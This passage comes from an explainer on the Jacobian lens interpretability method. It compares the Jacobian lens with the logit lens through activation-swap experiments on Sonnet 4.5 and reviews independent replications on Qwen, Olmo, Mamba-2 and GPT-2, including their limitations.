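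The reverse can happen as well. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a text with lines of similar width and had to do one of three things. The swap replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties:

| Task | Numbers in the Jacobian lens | Answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with line breaks in the right place | None | Breaks at about the right width | No change |
| Give the number of characters per line | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
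| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The model needs some measure of line width to break the lines correctly, yet the Jacobian lens showed no number until a question required one. This pattern held for eleven passages. An empty reading from the Jacobian lens, like one from the logit lens, is therefore poor evidence that information is absent.

These tests suggest that the Jacobian lens might not find the missing count in Qwen3. In a broader set of swaps among countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 succeeded, and number words did poorly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers in directions that don't match the lens's directions for number words. The lens can reveal a hidden count only if later layers tend to convert counts into number words in ordinary text. In the version of the cat example where the later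 layers don't change the first coordinate, $J$ is the identity matrix, and the Jacobian lens ranks "3" first for both passages too.

### Independent checks

Others have reproduced the calculation. The code behind *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* matched the published lens for Qwen3.5-4B with a cosine similarity of 0.9984. According to its documentation, such scores are inflated because the identity part dominates the matrix. A model with random weights scored 0.509 against the trained one, but 0.008 once the identity part was subtracted. The match is close enough to rule out most coding errors, but it doesn't show whether the readings are meaningful.

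*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. One of the four significant claims it lists is that both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens can find intermediate variables, but the Jacobian lens does so better. The replication is the most direct independent support for the paper as a whole and suggests that the findings aren't limited to Anthropic's own models.

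The tutorial *The Jacobian lens* compares the two lenses on Qwen3.5-0.8B. The Jacobian lens ranked the intermediate concept higher than the logit lens did in 59.5% of cases at layer 17, where its advantage was greatest, and in 15.8% of cases in the early layers. For a French sentence about the season after summer, the Jacobian lens ranked "season" and "summer" near first around layers 16 and 17, while the logit lens ranked them 999th or worse. The overall advantage is much smaller than this example suggests, and 59.5% is the highest result from many layers, so part of that figure may be luck.

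In Wang and Reid's Mamba-2 results for the residual stream, the Jacobian lens did better than the logit lens on three of six groups of prompts. It did worse on multilingual prompts, order of operations and poetry, where its lead in Sonnet 4.5 had been large. Its advantage therefore seems to depend on the model.

An attempt to replicate the gain on GPT-2 failed. Across 60 prompts, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved its average rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, still far behind the logit lens. On Sonnet 4.5, leaving out the first few tokens did not help meaningfully, so the fit seems to be much more fragile on GPT-2.

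This is a weak refutation. The main measure was agreement with the next token, on which Gurnee and colleagues had already found the Jacobian lens the worst of the three. The test also used GPT-2, which suits the logit lens unusually well, and didn't look for intermediate concepts. The Jacobian lens also did worse on a second measure, the probability of tokens up to five places ahead, which is closer to the lens's purpose. But that measure scores the exact words that follow, whereas the lens averages over many possible continuations.

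When only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries were kept in the same experiment, the Jacobian lens moved ahead on rank at 7 of 11 layers. Across all 60 prompts, however, the altered lens had only nine different top tokens, mostly fillers such as commas and spaces. A lens can improve its average rank just by favouring common tokens, so it is worth checking the tokens themselves before trusting the rank.

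The gain on Qwen3.5-0.8B suggests that a model doesn't have to be large to benefit from the Jacobian lens. The checks can't otherwise separate the effect of size from that of architecture, because they used different prompts and measures as well as different models. *jspace lenses* provides fitted lenses for five open models, including Gemma 4 models of two sizes. A fairer test would run the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on the same prompts in several sizes of several model families.
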